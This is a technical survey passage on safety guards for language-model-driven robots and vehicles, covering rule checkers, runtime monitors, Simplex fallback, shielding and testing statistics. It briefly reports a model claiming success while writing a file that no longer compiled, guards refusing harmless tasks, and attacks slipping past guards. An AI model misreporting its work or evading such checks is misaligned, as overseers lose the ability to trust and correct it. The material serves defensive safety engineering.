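Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe and 30 harmless scenarios. Monitors built from the model's records caught 41 of the 70 hazards, and monitors built from records that people had labelled caught 54. The remaining 16 were hazards that no monitor covered, such as reactions that release heat, so better translation could have caught at most 13 more. The paper also reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%, but this compares an untrained translator with the finished one, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having a guard. In 14 simulated laboratory tasks, the monitors intervened in less than 0.5% of control steps, and the robot's success rate did not fall in any task. The system has not been tested on a real robot.

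The hospital's safety target was based on the rule checker missing 1 in 100 hazardous plans. In its makers' own tests, RoboGuard missed about 1 in 40 of the plans produced by the strongest offline attack, and LabGuard missed 29 of 70 hazards. The hospital's checker has an easier job because it handles five actions in a known building and faces few deliberate attacks, but the team can't assume a miss rate of 1 in 100 without testing it.

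### Judging the action, not the diagnosis

A model that advises plant operators moves nothing itself, but its advice can still lead to an accident. It may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading, or that the operator has no authority to take. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, therefore assess the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. The model's advice becomes a structured record, which has to pass five gates:

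- Record: is it complete, and does it match the description of the plant?
- Evidence: are the readings behind it valid and recent?
- Hazard: does it address the danger that matters for this decision?
- Admissibility: do the procedures and the adviser's level of authority allow the action?
- Consequences: does the plant stay within safe limits for long enough afterwards?

Advice that fails any gate gets no score at all. Advice that passes them gets a weighted score:

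A = 0.15 × evidence + 0.15 × hazard + 0.20 × admissibility + 0.30 × consequences + 0.20 × usefulness

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. Without the gates, a forbidden action with perfect marks elsewhere would score 0.80 and could outrank permitted but less effective advice. The gates also allow "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper answers, so a model isn't penalized for declining to act on bad data. One test case, for a distillation column, requires escalation because the adviser lacks the authority to act.

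ADMITBench's gates use fixed rules and simulations, with no language model as the main judge, so the same record gets the same verdict each time. Misra and colleagues point out that this repeatability doesn't make the underlying engineering judgements right. The benchmark covers two plant types so far, both written by the same team, and its August 2026 white paper reports no results for any model. It is also an offline test and does not guard a running plant.

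### Checking requirements and design models

When engineers use a model to help build a system, the output to check is a document or a design. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, studied the routine car-industry task of identifying changes between two versions of a long requirements document. They first gave a language model the whole task in one large prompt. The model invented details, skipped instructions and missed changes, and fixing one problem in the prompt often caused another. Larger models helped but did not eliminate the errors.

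The researchers then divided the work between a program and a language model. The program splits both documents into sections. For each section of the new version, the model gives only the identifiers of the corresponding old sections, and the program fetches their text, so the model can't misquote it. The model then lists the changes and has to copy the supporting words from each version.

The companies' own documents are confidential, so the test used versions 3.1 and 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, a public standard for development processes. Each version is more than 100 pages long. Engineers reviewed the reference answers. The section-by-section method found clearly more of the matching sections than the single prompt did. Combining the answers of three different models raised recall, the share of matching sections found, to 0.79. Cheng and colleagues kept every section that any model named,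 because a majority vote would have discarded matches that only one model found.

This policy also lets in wrong matches, so a conventional program checks each one. It compares the new section's wording with that of the proposed match and some randomly chosen old sections. If 30% or more of the random sections are at least as similar to the new section as the proposed match is, the program discards the match. Precision, the share of proposed matches that were right, rose to 0.87, and recall fell slightly. The system still missed about a fifth of the matching sections, any of which could contain a changed safety requirement.

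In the next stage, the model updates the design, making one small change for each changed requirement. Cheng and colleagues use the example of automatic emergency braking, with the design written in SysML v2, a formal language for describing systems. After every change, a compiler checks the syntax, and a static analysis, which examines the design without running it, looks for faults such as two components sending signals to the same input. In one recurring error, the model reported success but had replaced a double colon with a full stop while writing the final file, which then no longer compiled. When a check fails, the toolchain restores the last version that passed every check and reports the failure.

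Cheng and colleagues give no error rates for this stage. These checks test necessary conditions, so they can show that a design is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a design with the wrong speed threshold for braking would still compile. Small changes also make such errors easier to catch, because an engineer can check one new threshold against its requirement much more easily than a rewritten design.

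### Where explicit rules fail

Rules cover only foreseen hazards, which is why LabGuard missed 16 scenarios even with perfect labels. Its developers can add monitors for heat-releasing reactions, but the list will never be complete. RoboGuard derives formulas from broad rules, which covers more situations but can introduce translation errors. The hospital could use both approaches. People would approve fixed rules for known hazards, and a language model could add temporary prohibitions but never remove an approved rule.

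A wrong scene record undermines a rule checker just as it undermines a proof, and Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map among RoboGuard's requirements. The problem remains when software builds the plan directly from the rules instead of checking it afterwards, as the robot planner in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) does. Its plans are correct only relative to the translated instruction, the objects linked to that instruction and the modelled actions. People can catch some of these errors if they see the translation and the chosen objects. Expiry times and "unknown" entries catch others, and a sensor that doesn't depend on the scene record, such as the wristband scanner, catches more.

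Strict rules can also stop useful work. LabGuard's monitors interrupted 4 of the 30 harmless scenarios even with perfect labels. RoboGuard completed all the harmless tasks its developers set, but those mostly involved finding and inspecting things. In the rerun with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it completed only 72.9% of tasks. Repairing a plan instead of refusing it recovers some of the lost work, though it takes time and the new plan may also be unsafe. *U-Define* has users separate hard limits from preferences, so a plan can go ahead without satisfying every preference. RuleGraph completed all 40 of its harmless test instructions. The set is small, but the result shows that a guard can be strict about hazards without refusing ordinary requests.

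### A second language model as judge

Some requirements, such as not embarrassing a patient in front of visitors, are hard to express as formal rules. For these, a team could ask a second language model whether each plan is acceptable. *As You Wish* (2026), a paper on planning for farm robots, uses an independent, "uninformed" language model in place of human oversight, alongside a conventional model checker that tests the plan against temporal-logic rules.

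Judges of this kind make many mistakes. *EMBGuard* (2026) compared models with four people on recognising potential risks in robot tasks, using a balanced sample. The people scored 85.6 and the best model, GPT-5.1, scored 55.5. Newer models may do better, but models show similar weaknesses when they judge results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 13 vision-language judges that had to decide whether a robot arm had done its task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. More information doesn't always help a judge. In the simulated home, guards that had worked from text alone consistently became weaker when they were also given the robot's camera image.

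A judge can also make the same errors as the planner, particularly if both come from the same developer or read the same wrong transcript. RoboGuard used GPT-4o as both its planner and its rule translator. Hiding the user's words from the translator protects it from manipulation, but not from a knowledge gap that both copies of the model share. Using different models, as Cheng and colleagues did, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

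Even so, a judge can outperform formal rules. In the rerun of the RoboGuard benchmark, a single language-model judge let through 2 of 70 attacks, compared with 7 for RoboGuard, and completed more tasks. This is one small test of one model, but it is a reason to use judges as well as rules. It is safest to let the judge veto plans that the rules accept but never approve plans that they reject. Its mistakes then prevent some deliveries but don't bypass the rules.

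### One guardrail or several

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen et al., 2026) argues that no single mechanism can cover every aspect of robot safety. A filter on physical movement can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A language-based judge might, but it can't react fast enough to prevent a collision. Neither ensures that people find the robot predictable. Training can't guarantee safe behaviour either, so the paper proposes separate modules outside the model that engineers can verify and update independently. One module would screen plans and another would limit movements.

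This position paper reports no experiment, but other results support it. Wang and colleagues found that none of their six guards was the best at all three of preventing harm, allowing harmless tasks and running quickly. When Yang and colleagues made a simulated robot pour liquids under a deliberately weak controller, their complete set of safeguards raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. The best single safeguard, a limit on movements, raised it to 30%.

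Every module also adds false alarms. If four modules each independently stop 5% of harmless requests, together they stop 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, which would be 185 of the invented ward's 1,000 daily requests. Kim and colleagues suggest dividing the caution between the layers instead of making each one strict enough to work alone. For example, the plan checker could be strict about which patient gets a tray, while the motion layer handles the distance to a visitor's feet, which it measures continuously.

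## Monitoring and safe fallback during operation

A plan can pass every rule check and still become dangerous while the robot carries it out. Suppose the hypothetical delivery robot has permission to drive down corridor C, and ten seconds later somebody pushes a bed out of a side room. The plan checker ran before the bed appeared, so the robot also needs protection while it moves. Runtime assurance provides this by checking the system as it runs and handing over to a trusted fallback before the system becomes unsafe.

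### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the Foundation Model Assurance Stack also uses. Simplex has three parts. A high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. This controller can be a neural network, or a language model with the software that carries out its plans. A high-assurance controller does something much simpler, such as braking, and engineers have proved how it behaves. A decision module chooses many times a second which of the two controls the machine.

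The module has to switch early, because the fallback needs time and space to work. Engineers therefore define a set R of recoverable states. A state is a description of the moment in numbers, such as position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. It belongs to R if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the system safe from then on. Let x be the current state, u the action that the high-performance controller proposes, and f(x, u) the state that this action will have produced by the next decision. The rule is:

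apply u if f(x, u) ∈ R; otherwise hand over to the fallback

This rule allows an action only if the fallback could still rescue the system afterwards. It also protects the system at every later step. The system starts in R, and every action the module allows leaves it in R. The module rejects an action before the system takes it, so the system is still in R and the fallback still works. The argument does not depend on the quality of the high-performance controller, which makes the architecture attractive for generative models. It does assume correct measurements of x, a correct prediction f and a correct set R.

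### A braking example

Suppose the invented robot drives at v = 1 m/s towards a parked bed. It needs τ = 0.3 seconds to react, counted from the distance measurement to the moment the brakes engage. It brakes at b = 1 m/s², and the team wants a margin m of 0.2 metres. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the distance that a mobile robot needs as

d = vτ + v²/(2b) + m

which is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0 metre here. R contains every state in which the nearest obstacle is at least this far away. The module decides every 0.1 seconds, and the robot covers 0.1 metres in that time.

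| Distance to the bed now | Distance at the next decision | Module's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 1.15 m | Continue |
| 1.15 m | 1.05 m | Continue |
| 1.05 m | 0.95 m | Brake |

The robot rolls 0.3 metres before the brakes engage, needs another 0.5 metres to stop, and comes to rest 0.25 metres from the bed. A module that checked only the current distance would have let the robot continue at 1.05 metres and braked at 0.95, and the robot would have stopped inside the margin.

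The distance the robot needs depends heavily on the assumptions. If a wet floor halves the braking power, the robot needs 1.5 metres. If a person walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, they cover 1.8 metres in the 1.3 seconds it takes to stop, so it needs 2.8 metres. Errors in measuring the distance also matter. In Or's example, a warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres, but something blocks its sensors and it can rely on only 0.8 metres, so it must not continue, however confident the model is.

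### Switching, filtering and shielding

Full braking at 1.05 metres is an example of switching, in which the fallback replaces the high-performance controller. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to the controller's action that keeps it safe. For the invented robot, the filter would choose the highest speed from which the robot can still stop 0.2 metres from the bed, which is 0.96 m/s at 0.95 metres away and 0.64 m/s at 0.6 metres. The robot would therefore slow smoothly as it approached.

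Filtering keeps more of the original behaviour, but it has drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and that for many machines nobody can guarantee that it finishes in time. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter can also turn on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. Blending the two controllers' commands avoids sudden jumps but is hard to prove safe. For example, if one controller steers left around a bed and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

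Shielding blocks actions that violate a formal rule. It suits systems that choose from a fixed list of actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe software that calculates in advance, for every state s and action a, the probability of breaking the rule if the system takes a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

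risk(s, a) ≤ δ

where δ is a limit that the user sets. A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the system chooses, and a post-shield replaces a forbidden choice afterwards. With a pre-shield, the invented robot's language model would not even have "hand over" on its list while the robot is in a corridor.

Pranger and Könighofer trained simulated agents to cross a slippery grid beside lava, averaging five runs per setting. Without a shield, the agent learned to reach the goal fairly well but fell into the lava throughout training. With a shield and δ set to 1% or 0.1%, it fell in only a few times and earned a high reward earlier. However, the shield needs a model of the surroundings, and the software can handle only small numbers of states so far, so a busy ward would need a much simplified model.

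*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which RobustifAI helped to fund, sorts states by what the shield can still do. In a safe state every action is acceptable, and in a critical state only some are. In a dangerous state the system has not yet broken the safety rule, but no action meets the safety limit, so the shield allows only the least risky one. In an unsafe state the system has already broken the rule. For example, a vehicle at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. Keeping its speed would take it to position 5, where even braking could not prevent a collision, so the state is critical and the shield allows only braking.

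A shield is usually a table too large for anyone to read. One for a simulated three-lane motorway with variable speed had 232,216 entries. The study explained this shield with small decision trees. One tree, with 57 nodes, classifies the situation, and others, averaging 45 nodes, show which actions the shield allows and why. The study measured the size of these explanations, but whether people understand them has not yet been tested.

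### Interrupting less often

Engineers can rarely calculate R exactly, so they use a smaller set that they can prove lies inside R. If this set is much too small, the fallback keeps interrupting good driving. Jäger and colleagues reduced this problem for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path on a pavement.

The fallbacks are several versions of one simple path-following controller, with different speeds and look-ahead distances. Each version has a recoverable set for each range of path curvature, calculated before the robot drives. During driving, the module uses only the sets for the bends ahead, and it allows an action if at least one fallback could recover from the result. It hands control back only when the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path, so that control does not switch back and forth at the edge.

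The robot stayed within its limit when the researchers injected faults. On the physical robot, the module also protected a neural controller trained by imitating demonstrations. Decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

The proof covers only the robot's equations of motion. When a simulated robot followed those equations exactly, predicting one step ahead was enough. In a more realistic simulation that included effects the equations leave out, the researchers had to determine by experiment how far ahead the module must predict. They then confirmed on the hardware that the result was about right.

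### Checking a language model's driving decisions

In traffic, the prediction has to include what other drivers might do. Reachability analysis does this by calculating every state a system could reach, instead of a single expected path. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applied it to driving decisions from the language model GPT-4o.

The model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three manoeuvres, each combining a speed change with a choice of lane. A program then calculates every position the car could reach while performing the top-ranked manoeuvre and avoiding the space that other vehicles may occupy. If no position remains at some moment within the planning period, the program rejects the manoeuvre as unsafe and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe path, such as braking to a standstill.

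In one test, a user told the car to "drive faster" as it approached a junction. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, its second was to enter that lane at constant speed, and its third was to slow down in the current lane. Only slowing down passed the check. When the researchers also required the car to obey traffic rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed, slowing down failed too, and the car braked to a stop.

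They then compared their system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that has a memory and reviews its own decisions. The table shows results from the hardest of three simulated motorway settings, with 30 runs per method.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Average distance in completed runs | Time in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, one likely prediction per vehicle | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
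| SanDRA, all predicted movements | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all predicted movements and traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

The check worked reliably only when it covered everything the other vehicles could do within the assumed limits. With one likely prediction per vehicle, SanDRA completed 83.3% of runs in the lightest traffic, compared with 93.3% for DiLu. Adding the traffic rules made the car brake about a quarter of the time, partly because many runs began with the vehicles already too close together.

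### When the answer comes too late

Lin and colleagues also measured response times. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average, a small model running locally took 0.67 seconds, and the safety check took 0.033 seconds. The simulated car made five decisions a second, so the simulation must have paused for the answers, which a real car can't do. If the invented robot's braking depended on an answer that took 5.56 seconds, its stopping distance at 1 m/s would grow from 1.0 metre to almost 6.3 metres.

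The language model should therefore choose destinations while faster software handles the movement. Checking all 12 possible manoeuvres took less time than getting GPT-4o's top three. A designer could use the checking program as a pre-shield, which removes unsafe manoeuvres before the model chooses from the rest.

Language models' response times also vary, which makes them hard to plan for. *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) describes a simulated coach that advises a learner driver and can brake for them. The researchers timed three sizes of Llama 3 300 times each and used each model's slowest time as its deadline: 186 milliseconds for 1 billion parameters, 250 for 8 billion and 613 for 70 billion. If an answer misses its deadline, the program stops waiting and runs a fixed fallback, such as emergency braking or pulling over.

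The fastest model gave such poor instructions that the car failed to stop at a stop sign. The largest model needed the fewest interventions and stopped the car closest to the sign, but at 18 m/s, the speed in one test, a car travels 11 metres in 613 milliseconds. These models are old and the driver followed a script, so the exact times matter less than the trade-off between speed and quality.

The deadline was the slowest of 300 measured response times, yet some answers missed it. Some misses are expected even under unchanged conditions, because a new answer has a 1 in 301 chance of being slower than all 300 before it. At ten requests a second, that is a miss about every 30 seconds. Prahlad and colleagues add that the rest of the program also slowed the model. Emergency braking twice a minute would be dangerous on a busy road, so the first response to a miss should be milder, such as briefly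 ignoring the coach while a separate controller keeps a safe distance.

Their program does make such failures repeatable. If the same answers arrive at the same times, the car always behaves the same way, so engineers can replay an incident and test whether a new fallback would have prevented it.

### Monitors for inputs and outputs

Inputs unlike the training and test data can also trigger a fallback, because the model may be unreliable on them. A simple monitor converts each camera image into a list of numbers and measures its distance to the nearest image in that data. The team might set the alarm at the distance that 99% of ordinary images stay below. Smoke in the corridor or disinfectant on the lens should then trigger it.

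This threshold also flags 1% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, the hypothetical robot would have six false alarms a minute. The team could require alarms on several images in a row and have the robot slow down instead of stopping. Or describes a principle that produces this behaviour: authorise an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the evidence. As the images get worse, more states are possible, so the distance the robot can rely on shrinks and the braking rule lowers its speed. But the alarm detects unfamiliar inputs, which are not always dangerous. New curtains would trigger it, and it would miss a hazard in a familiar-looking scene, such as a glass door that the camera has never detected.

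A monitor can instead estimate the risk directly. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use simulated runs to learn how a system moves between states and what its sensors report in each. Their monitor then uses a series of noisy readings to calculate the probability that the system will break its safety rule within a set number of steps. Limited data can't give exact probabilities for the learned model, so the monitor stores a range for each one and reports the highest risk that the ranges allow.

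In a test where one robot had to avoid another, a monitor that used single values instead of ranges underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases. The monitor that used ranges almost always erred on the side of caution. The ranges increased the time per estimate from 1.8 to 20 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for the hypothetical robot's decisions. In a large simulation of an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, however, every method's estimates were far from ideal.

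Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, look for similar inputs that received different outputs. Their tool, Clemont, stores every input x with its output z. It raises an alarm when a new pair (x, z) and an old pair (x′, z′) satisfy

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and distance(z, z′) > δ

where ε and δ are limits that the user sets. Clemont then shows the conflicting cases to a person. It needs no access to the inside of the model, and it worked with networks of more than 350 million parameters, taking between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision. That is too slow for braking but fast enough for a request on a ward. Even models with special training for robustness produced many alarms.

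In the invented hospital, such a monitor should react if "Take Mrs Lind her lunch" leads to bed 15 and "Bring Mrs Lind her lunch" leads to bed 50. The input has to include the ward list, because Mrs Lind may have moved. The monitor can't identify which plan is wrong and, like any check for agreement, it misses an error that both share. Gupta and colleagues tested it on models that sort inputs into categories, so a team using it with a planner would also have to define when two plans count as different.

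### Driving safely to the wrong place

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail at its job. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, add the mission to the Simplex condition. Let P be the set of states in which the driving is safe, and M the set from which the vehicle can still pass its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its fuel budget. The monitor allows a command only if every predicted state over the next H steps lies in both:

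x(t + k) ∈ P ∩ M for k = 1, …, H

The researchers injected faults into the commands of a simulated car's planner. Some faults made the car skip a checkpoint, some sent it into a restricted area, and some wasted so much of its budget that it could not finish. The researchers tested each method in 108 runs.

| Protection | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
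| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Driving and mission, predicted ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

Ordinary Simplex detected none of the faults, because they didn't necessarily make the driving unsafe. Checking the mission rules without prediction detected many faults but saved no missions, since by then it was often too late. Even the best method failed on more than a quarter of its runs. Its fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane, so it can't return the car to a checkpoint it has already passed.

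### When the fallback is not safe

Some tasks have no safe stopping state. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and the robot arms that Stefanakos and colleagues designed for breast X-rays can't let go of a patient who needs support. Lin and colleagues therefore require a fail-safe path to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. On a motorway, that can mean following the car ahead under a proven cruise controller. The invented robot must keep exits clear, so R excludes any state from which braking would end in a doorway, and the robot waits outside the doorway until the space beyond is free.

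The guarantee also applies only while the system is in R, and a change in the surroundings can take it out of R. Suppose a child steps out of a side room 0.4 metres in front of the robot. At 1 m/s the robot needs 0.8 metres to stop, even without a margin, so nothing the monitor does after the child appears can prevent the collision. At 0.6 m/s the robot needs only 0.36 metres. The team therefore has to lower the speed limit beside doors in advance.

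Shared sensors are harder to deal with. The monitor, the fallback and the model may all rely on the same camera, in which case none of them can detect an obstacle missing from its images. The system then keeps running normally while acting on a false picture, which Or calls a silent failure. The hospital's safety target assumed that the rule checker and the motion layer fail independently, so that a hazardous plan would get past both once in 10,000 days. If half of the plans that the checker misses get through because the camera missed an obstacle, and the motion layer uses the same camera, a hazardous plan would get past both about every 200 days. A separate laser scanner or a contact-sensitive bumper would restore much of the independence.

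Physical monitors cannot detect some harms, such as a tray that holds someone else's medicine, which is why the invented robot needs its wristband scanner. To bring the scanner into the Simplex condition, the team makes the scan result part of the state, as Tsai and Hariri did with checkpoints. R then includes only handovers that the scanner has approved, and the fallback is to lock the tray and call a nurse. That fallback is safe only for a limited time. A diabetic patient who needs insulin comes to harm if the tray stays locked and nobody comes, so the call needs a deadline and a second person to alert when it passes.

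## Testing, and how much a test can prove

The safety target for the hypothetical delivery robot depends on error rates that nobody has measured yet. The team assumed that the language model writes a hazardous plan for 1 in 1,000 instructions, and that the rule checker and the motion layer each miss 1 in 100 of the hazardous plans that reach them. The team must test whether the real rates are that low.

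### From the model to the ward

The team needs tests at four levels, because each level brings in failures that the level below can't show.

| Level | What the team tests | A failure that would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Plans for typed requests | Speech recognition turns "fifteen" into "fifty" |
| Component | Speech recogniser, rule checker and scanner, each against its contract | The map and the ward list use different room numbers |
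| Whole system | Complete deliveries in simulation and on an empty ward | Nurses bypass the scanner because wet wristbands don't scan |
| System with users | Deliveries with staff and patients | A combination of events too rare to occur during the trial |

A language model that plans 99% of a benchmark's requests correctly may do much worse on the ward, because the benchmark contains clean text and the robot receives transcripts from a noisy corridor. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors also build up over a task when agents observe, reason and act in a loop. If a delivery took ten steps and each succeeded 99% of the time, only about 90% of deliveries would succeed. Zheng and colleagues note that a system can also fail through a series of decisions that each look plausible. For example, the robot might stop in a doorway to let a porter pass, detect the door closing behind it, and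 roll forward into the porter's path.

They therefore recommend conformance testing, which compares the behaviour of the whole system with its written requirements instead of scoring the model's accuracy. For the invented robot, a program could read the log of every test delivery and look for any tray that unlocked away from the matching bed. The log would also show the conditions that produced each violation, such as the lighting and the age of the ward list, so engineers could group similar violations to find a common cause.

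### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above 3/n.

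| Claim about the invented robot | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| The model writes at most 1 hazardous plan in 1,000 instructions | 3,000 instructions |
| The checker misses at most 1 in 100 hazardous plans | 300 hazardous plans |
| The motion layer misses at most 1 in 100 | 300 hazardous plans |
| The whole robot acts hazardously at most once in 3.65 million instructions | 11 million instructions |

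One robot receiving 1,000 instructions a day would take 30 years to finish the last test. A hundred robots could finish it in about 110 days, but the patients on their wards would be the test subjects. Testing the layers separately takes much less testing overall.

The numbers in the table are minimums. A checker that misses exactly 1 in 100 plans has a 5% chance of passing the 300-plan test. One that misses 1 in 200 passes only 22% of the time, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 passes 74%, so a checker has to be far better than its target to be likely to pass. If the checker misses one plan in the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 470 plans to support the same claim. Each 95% bound can also be wrong, so for 95% confidence that all three layer claims hold together, the team must use a bound of about 4.1/n instead of 3/n, which takes 4,100 instructions and 410 plans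 for each of the other layers.

Dividing the target also assumes that the layers fail independently. To avoid that assumption, the team would have to test the motion layer on hazardous plans that the checker missed. If the checker misses 1 in 100, collecting 300 missed plans takes 30,000 hazardous plans. At one hazardous plan per 1,000 instructions, that is 30 million instructions, more than testing the whole robot would take. The reduction in testing therefore depends on the layers failing independently, which they might not do if they share a camera.

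### Why generative systems strain the assumptions

The rule of three requires independent trials, representative cases and a system that stays the same.

Independence is easy to lose when a language model writes the tests, because it can produce any number of variations on one idea. Suppose the 300 hazardous plans are 30 rewordings of each of ten dangers. A checker that catches one version will probably catch the others, so the team has closer to ten trials than 300. Ten clean trials show only that the miss rate is below about 26%. Running the same request 30 times likewise adds no new situations and measures only how much the output varies for that request.

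Representative cases are hard to collect. Real hazardous plans should occur about once a day, so collecting 300 would take ten months, and the team will have to write most of the cases itself. Cases the team writes cover only dangers that somebody thought of. For example, a test set built from the rules of LabGuard, the laboratory guard, would have left out the 16 hazards that none of its monitors covered. The way people word their requests also changes. After a month with the robot, nurses may shorten "Take Mrs Lind her lunch" to "Lind, lunch", which was not in the test set.

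The system rarely stays the same for long. Suppose the supplier replaces the language model every three months. The robot then handles about 90,000 instructions per version, and even if none goes wrong, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 30,000, about 120 times weaker than the target. A repair also means that testing must start again. If the checker misses a plan and engineers fix it, rerunning the old plans shows mainly that the fix works on those plans.

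### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a system's output stays acceptable across a stated range of disturbances. For an input x it is

PR(x) = P(the output for x + ε is acceptable), with ε drawn from ω

Here ε is a disturbance, such as background noise, and ω is the distribution that specifies how likely each disturbance is. Adversarial robustness is much stricter. It is 1 if no disturbance within a set limit causes a failure, and 0 otherwise.

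The usual estimate comes from sampling. For the invented robot, the team could mix a recording of "Take Mrs Lind her lunch" with 10,000 clips of ward noise of up to 70 decibels and count the correct plans. If 9,950 are correct, the estimate is 99.5%, give or take 0.14 percentage points. Averaging such estimates over many instructions gives a figure for the whole robot. But the figure holds only for noise like that in the clips, and a ward with more alarms and fewer rattling trolleys has a different ω.

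*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which ω, the distribution of disturbances, is unknown. It looks for the least favourable distribution of disturbances up to a given size. The researchers train a small neural network to generate disturbances that bring a fixed image classifier as close as possible to wrong answers. They then draw new disturbances from the trained network, add them to images not used in that training, and count how many of the classifier's answers stay right.

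The table shows their results for ResNet18, an image classifier, on small photographs in ten categories. Each colour value could change by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the percentages cover only photographs that the model classified correctly without noise.

| Disturbance | Answers that stay right |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian (bell-shaped) random noise | 95.3% |
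| Learned unfavourable noise | 76.3% |
| Worst disturbance that a standard attack found | 3.1% |

An engineer who assumed Gaussian noise would expect about 5% errors, but another kind of noise within the same limit causes about 24%. The attack's result overstates the error rate to expect in most hospital corridors, because the noise there is not chosen to exploit the classifier's weak points.

The estimator is more cautious than guessing the noise distribution, but it doesn't provide a guaranteed minimum. In theory, the worst noise that adapts to each image does at least as much damage as the worst noise that doesn't. But in one comparison, 84.2% of answers survived the adaptive noise and only 73.3% survived the other kind, so the search had not found the worst adaptive distribution. The experiments cover only image classifiers. To use the method on the robot, the team would have to decide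 what counts as an acceptable plan and how loud or distorted the sound may become.

### Scenarios and simulation

Disturbing one input tests one response, but a collision develops over several seconds. Testers of vehicles and robots therefore use scenarios, which describe a sequence of events that a simulator can run. Simulation is cheaper and safer than testing on closed tracks or public roads, and it lets testers repeat an event exactly.

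Generative models can write test scenarios from an instruction, an accident report or a video. A language model that writes simulator code directly may use commands that don't exist, so Zheng and colleagues recommend an intermediate step, as in the test tool TARGET. There, a language model translates a traffic rule into a short structured description, a conventional program checks the description, and other software chooses the route and numerical values and runs the scenario. Another tool, SAFE, starts from crash reports and sketches. If a check fails, the error message can go back to the model for another attempt.

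The hospital could use the same method. A language model would fill in the object, corridor, speed and starting point from an incident report about a runaway trolley. A program would check that the trolley fits the corridor, then vary its speed and distance over 200 runs. The pass criterion should come from the written requirements, because if the same model writes both the event and the expected result, one misunderstanding can affect both.

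Metamorphic testing doesn't require engineers to know the correct answer in advance. They change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes. DeepRoad, for example, turns pictures of a sunny road into rainy or snowy ones and checks whether the steering angle predicted by a driving system changes.

DeepRoad is among the 91 studies that Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They found six uses of generative AI: writing ordinary scenarios, writing dangerous ones, changing the conditions in existing scenarios, adding objects to them, reconstructing accidents and interpreting scenarios. Seventy of the studies concerned writing ordinary or dangerous scenarios.

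Nearly all the studies reported better results than the methods they compared against. Usually, though, they compared the scenarios themselves, most often on realism, and relatively few ran a simulator. Song and colleagues consider a simulator useful but not essential, which is reasonable for judging whether a scenario looks realistic. But finding out whether the scenario exposes a fault in the vehicle requires running it. In 67 of the studies, the target was a driving system in general, not a specific part or function, so it is often unclear which level the tests belong to.

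The review lists 27 limitations. Language models produced roads with the wrong number of lanes, and one failed to recognise "a car in front does not move" as a blocked road. They favoured common patterns and handled small numerical changes poorly, though such changes matter most in near misses. One traffic simulation tool generated some crashes that were not the tested car's fault, and another did worse with cyclists because its training data contained few of them. Most of the language models were versions of GPT-4 or older, and newer ones probably make fewer coding errors. Better coding doesn't supply the missing data about cyclists, so the tests may still be weakest in the same situations as the vehicle.

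### Searching for rare failures

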